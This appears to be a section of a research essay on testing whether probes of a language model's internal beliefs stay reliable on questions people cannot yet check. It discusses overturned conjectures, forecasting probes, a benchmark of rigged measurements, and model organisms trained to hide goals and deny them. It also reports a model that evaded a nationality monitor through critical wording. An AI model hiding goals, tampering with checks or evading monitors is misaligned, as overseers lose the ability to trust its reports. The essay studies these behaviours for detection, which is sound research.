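Researchers can label even specialist facts only because somebody already knows them. To test a probe beyond human knowledge, researchers could train it on claims that people can check, apply it to claims that nobody can settle yet, and store the scores until the answers arrive. A proof checker could settle a conjecture, events could settle a forecast, and a laboratory could measure whether a new compound binds to a protein. Researchers should again use models that range from weak to strong, and save the models' weights before the answers are known.

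The informative cases are the ones where the answer surprises experts. Suppose 100 conjectures are settled and 90 turn out as experts expected. A probe that only tracks expert opinion would be right 90% of the time but wrong about all ten surprises. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on the surprises separately. They should still keep the other 90 in the test, because a probe that always gave the opposite of the expert view would get every surprise right.

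If a probe correctly scored surprising results that the model had worked out for itself, that would be good evidence that the probe remains reliable, whereas scores that still matched the experts' mistaken view would be evidence against it. But the model may share that mistake, in which case even a perfect probe of its beliefs would give the wrong answer, so researchers need separate evidence of what the model had worked out.

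### The unit distance conjecture as a test case

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement known before 2026, a rescaled square grid, gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

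Mathematicians checked and simplified the disproof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which says perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. One of these mathematicians, Timothy Gowers, had thought a little about the problem but never about trying to disprove the conjecture, which he had considered unlikely to be false. Thomas Bloom thinks most human effort probably went into trying to prove it.

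If a researcher had probed the model on the statement "Erdős's unit distance conjecture is true", when they did so would determine whether the result could separate the model's belief from expert opinion.

| Time of the test | Expert opinion | Model's probable belief | Does the test separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model works on the problem | true | true or unsure | no |
| After it finds the disproof, before publication | true | false | yes |
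| After it trains on the published disproof | false | false | no |

Once the disproof is in the training data, a probe that reads what experts would say gives the same answer as one that reads the model's belief, so the model and the probe must both come from before that point. Researchers don't need to predict which conjecture will be disproved, because they can go back to a model whose training ended earlier. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post, describes asking Claude about another conjecture a couple of days after a counterexample appeared. Claude replied that the problem was still open, which shows how a training cutoff preserves the old state of knowledge.

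But an older model is useful only if it can find the disproof, which may take a lot of reasoning. OpenAI measured how its models' success rate on the problem varied with how much computation they could use while answering. A probe applied before any reasoning might find nothing because the model has not yet worked out the answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier probes that predicted, before a model answered, whether it would be right. These probes did better than chance on trivia but seemed to do less well on mathematical reasoning.

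Probing after the reasoning creates another problem. The model's notes now contain the disproof, so the probe could be tracking what a mathematician would conclude from them rather than what the model believes. To test this, researchers could also give the model flawed disproofs that convince human readers but fail a machine check. If the model recognises the flaw when asked neutrally, a probe that tracks its beliefs should separate the valid disproofs from the flawed ones, while a probe that tracks what readers would conclude would classify both as valid.

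The Jacobian conjecture has an answer that is easier to check. The conjecture is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a map in three variables whose determinant is −2 everywhere. The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

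Terence Tao calls verification of the counterexample extremely quick in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof. The label is therefore beyond dispute as long as the statement specifies three or more variables, since the two-variable case remains open. But the conjecture is a weaker test of whether a probe follows human expectation because, according to Claude's answer in the blog post, mathematicians had been divided over whether it was true.

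### Forecasts and harder mathematics

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran part of this experiment with forecasts in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to questions about future events would be correct. On a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.756, almost the same as the 0.758 of the model's stated confidence, but the probe was better calibrated. When the model's stated confidence was about 93%, its answers were correct only 70% of the time.

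On two general-purpose models, the probes also ranked answers better than stated confidence did, by 0.768 to 0.669 on GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 to 0.691 on GLM-4.5-Air. After the researchers removed cases in which an answer or a probability had leaked into the text the probe read, only the advantage on GLM-4.5-Air was statistically clear.

A forecasting probe can read a model's beliefs perfectly and still have an AUROC below 1, because nobody knows how the events will turn out. Suppose a model correctly gives half of its answers a 70% chance of being right and the other half a 30% chance. A probe that reads these beliefs perfectly has an AUROC of 0.70.

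The forecasts also varied widely in difficulty. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the articles seemed to contain an answer. The study also trained its probe on forecasts whose outcomes were already known, so it did not test whether a probe trained on claims people can check stays accurate on claims they can't.

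The same paper comes closer to that step in mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on 3,999 questions from a standard collection and tested it on 580 solutions to competition problems. On Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best measure based on output probabilities. This is encouraging, but the test pooled competitions of different difficulty, so the probe may have scored higher partly by recognising the harder problems.

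Sums would make it easy to vary difficulty, since a program can generate and check as many as researchers want. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes predicted the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, and concluded that models often encode the right result even when they give a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) used sums to test how well probes trained on easy questions work on hard ones. New conjectures would be less familiar to a model than sums, but it is hard to be sure they are new. *Gödel Test* (2025) gave GPT-5 five conjectures chosen to be easy for trained mathematicians, and acknowledged that some may already have appeared in the literature.

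### A benchmark for tampered measurements

Researchers can also simulate cases where what people observe differs from what is true. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the diamond vault into short Python programs. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and then a protector and a robber each run some code. One check measures the vault's shine, another measures its hardness, and a third looks for the word "Diamond" when the program prints the vault. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, and the protector's code has rigged the results of the other two checks, so all three pass even though the diamond is gone.

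The researchers first trained a model to predict the checks. They then looked for a probe that could detect whether the diamond was really there, using labels only from simple programs whose checks could be trusted. They scored the probe by AUROC, which measures how well it ranks programs that kept the diamond above programs that only appeared to. Three other datasets apply the same idea to edited texts, functions that pass their tests but may be wrong, and stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditors.

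Several methods beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, but none matched a probe trained with the true labels. On the stories, probes trained only on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank successful deception above real success. The best method there learned to recognise cases where the checks disagreed, a sign of failed tampering. No method clearly beat the baselines on the functions.

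Roger and colleagues used a different model for each dataset, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, so their results can't establish a trend with size. Running the diamond programs on a whole family of models would take fairly little work, because code generates both the programs and the labels. This experiment would show whether stronger models make it easier to detect the diamond or only easier to predict the checks.

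### More agents in the same prompt

If probes fail because capable models represent many people's beliefs, adding people to a prompt should make the probes fail more often. Researchers could test this with stories about 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 people, each with a known belief about a fact that the model has already learned. Half of the people in each story should be right, and in the one-person stories, the person should be right in half of the stories. The stories should imply each belief through what the person saw, so that a probe cannot succeed by matching a repeated word.

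The test should cover a family of models from small to frontier. If k is the number of agents and m is a model's capability score, researchers could fit the probe's error rate with

log(error / (1 − error)) = a + b log₂k + cm + dm log₂k

A positive d means that doubling the number of agents raises the odds of an error more on more capable models. For example, the error rate might rise from 10% with one agent to 12% with 16 on a weak model, and from 3% to 14% on a strong one. The strong model has the lower average across the two conditions, but its probe fails more often in the stories with 16 agents. If adding agents didn't raise the error rate at any level of capability, that would support continued reliability. A positive d would count against it, especially if the wrong scores matched a particular agent's belief.

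Longer stories could also raise the error rate just because they are harder to follow. A control with equally long stories, in which the extra agents hold beliefs about something unrelated, would separate the effect of conflicting beliefs from the effect of length. Smith and colleagues found that prompts can persuade a model, and the agents in a story might do the same, so after each story researchers should ask the model neutrally what it believes.

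### Hidden beliefs from several kinds of training

Cooney and colleagues trained all 13 of their organisms the same way, by building a system prompt into the model, and started from two closely related base models. A probe that worked on all 13 might still fail on a belief that arose differently. A broader test would plant the same beliefs in weaker and stronger models through several kinds of training, such as documents that present the belief as fact, built-in system prompts, and reinforcement learning that rewards acting on the belief without revealing it.

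Adding reinforcement learning to these experiments is useful but makes it harder to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It might have been hiding its reasons or have learned to use more critical wording without representing why.

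One team would train the models, check their beliefs and mix them with controls. Some controls would honestly deny a goal they don't have, and others would give false answers only as a reflex. A second team would train its probe on models from some of the training methods and fix the threshold. It would then submit the probe's verdicts on models from an unfamiliar method before learning which ones were lying. If the probe caught nearly as many lies there as on the familiar methods, with few false alarms on the controls, that would be strong evidence that it is reliable. If it flagged lies hardly more often than it flagged controls, it would have learned the effects of particular kinds of training. The teams should report the result for the method where the probe did worst, because an average over all methods could hide this failure.

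The first team can include only beliefs it can demonstrate, and these may be the easiest to detect. Researchers could estimate this bias by comparing the probe's accuracy on beliefs that several independent checks reveal with its accuracy on beliefs that only one check reveals. If the probe did much worse on the second group, it would probably do worse still on beliefs that no check can reveal.

Cooney and colleagues propose letting the first team train models to evade the detector. Otherwise the test could be easier than real use, because training a frontier model might put more pressure on a detector than a small research team can.

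### How many cases a claim of reliability needs

Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty about the error rate. If a probe's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a probe makes no errors in 300 cases, the upper bound on its error rate is therefore about 1%, and a single error raises that bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors. The bounds for missed lies and false alarms need separate samples. Confirming the false positive rate of 0.075% from the earlier example of rare lies would take about 4,000 honest answers with no false alarms.

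These figures assume independent cases, and 300 answers to ten questions are not independent. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers are worth about 19 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1% to about 14%. Overturned conjectures are even scarcer, and it may be hard to find five independent ones. If a probe made no errors on five, its error rate could still plausibly be as high as 45%. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) cites the paper by Alon and colleagues, so the two results may not be independent tests of what a model can discover.

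An error rate also does not directly give the chance that a particular model is lying. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a probe catches 37% of such lies at a 2% false positive rate, as the axial probe did on the median organism. If the probe passes the model's denial, the chance of a hidden goal is

(0.2 × 0.63) / (0.2 × 0.63 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 14%

Cooney and colleagues give a chance below 5% as an example of a claim that a safety argument might need. Getting below 5% from the same starting point would require a probe that caught about 80% of such lies.

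All of these bounds also assume that new cases resemble the tested ones. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) requires, for a related guarantee, that the validation and test cases be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would not change their statistical properties. A new model, an unfamiliar subject or a new kind of training can break this condition. So can a model that recognises the test and makes its lies easier to detect there than in ordinary use. If 2% of new cases are of an untested kind on which the probe always fails, an error rate of 1% becomes about 3%, however many cases the researchers tested.
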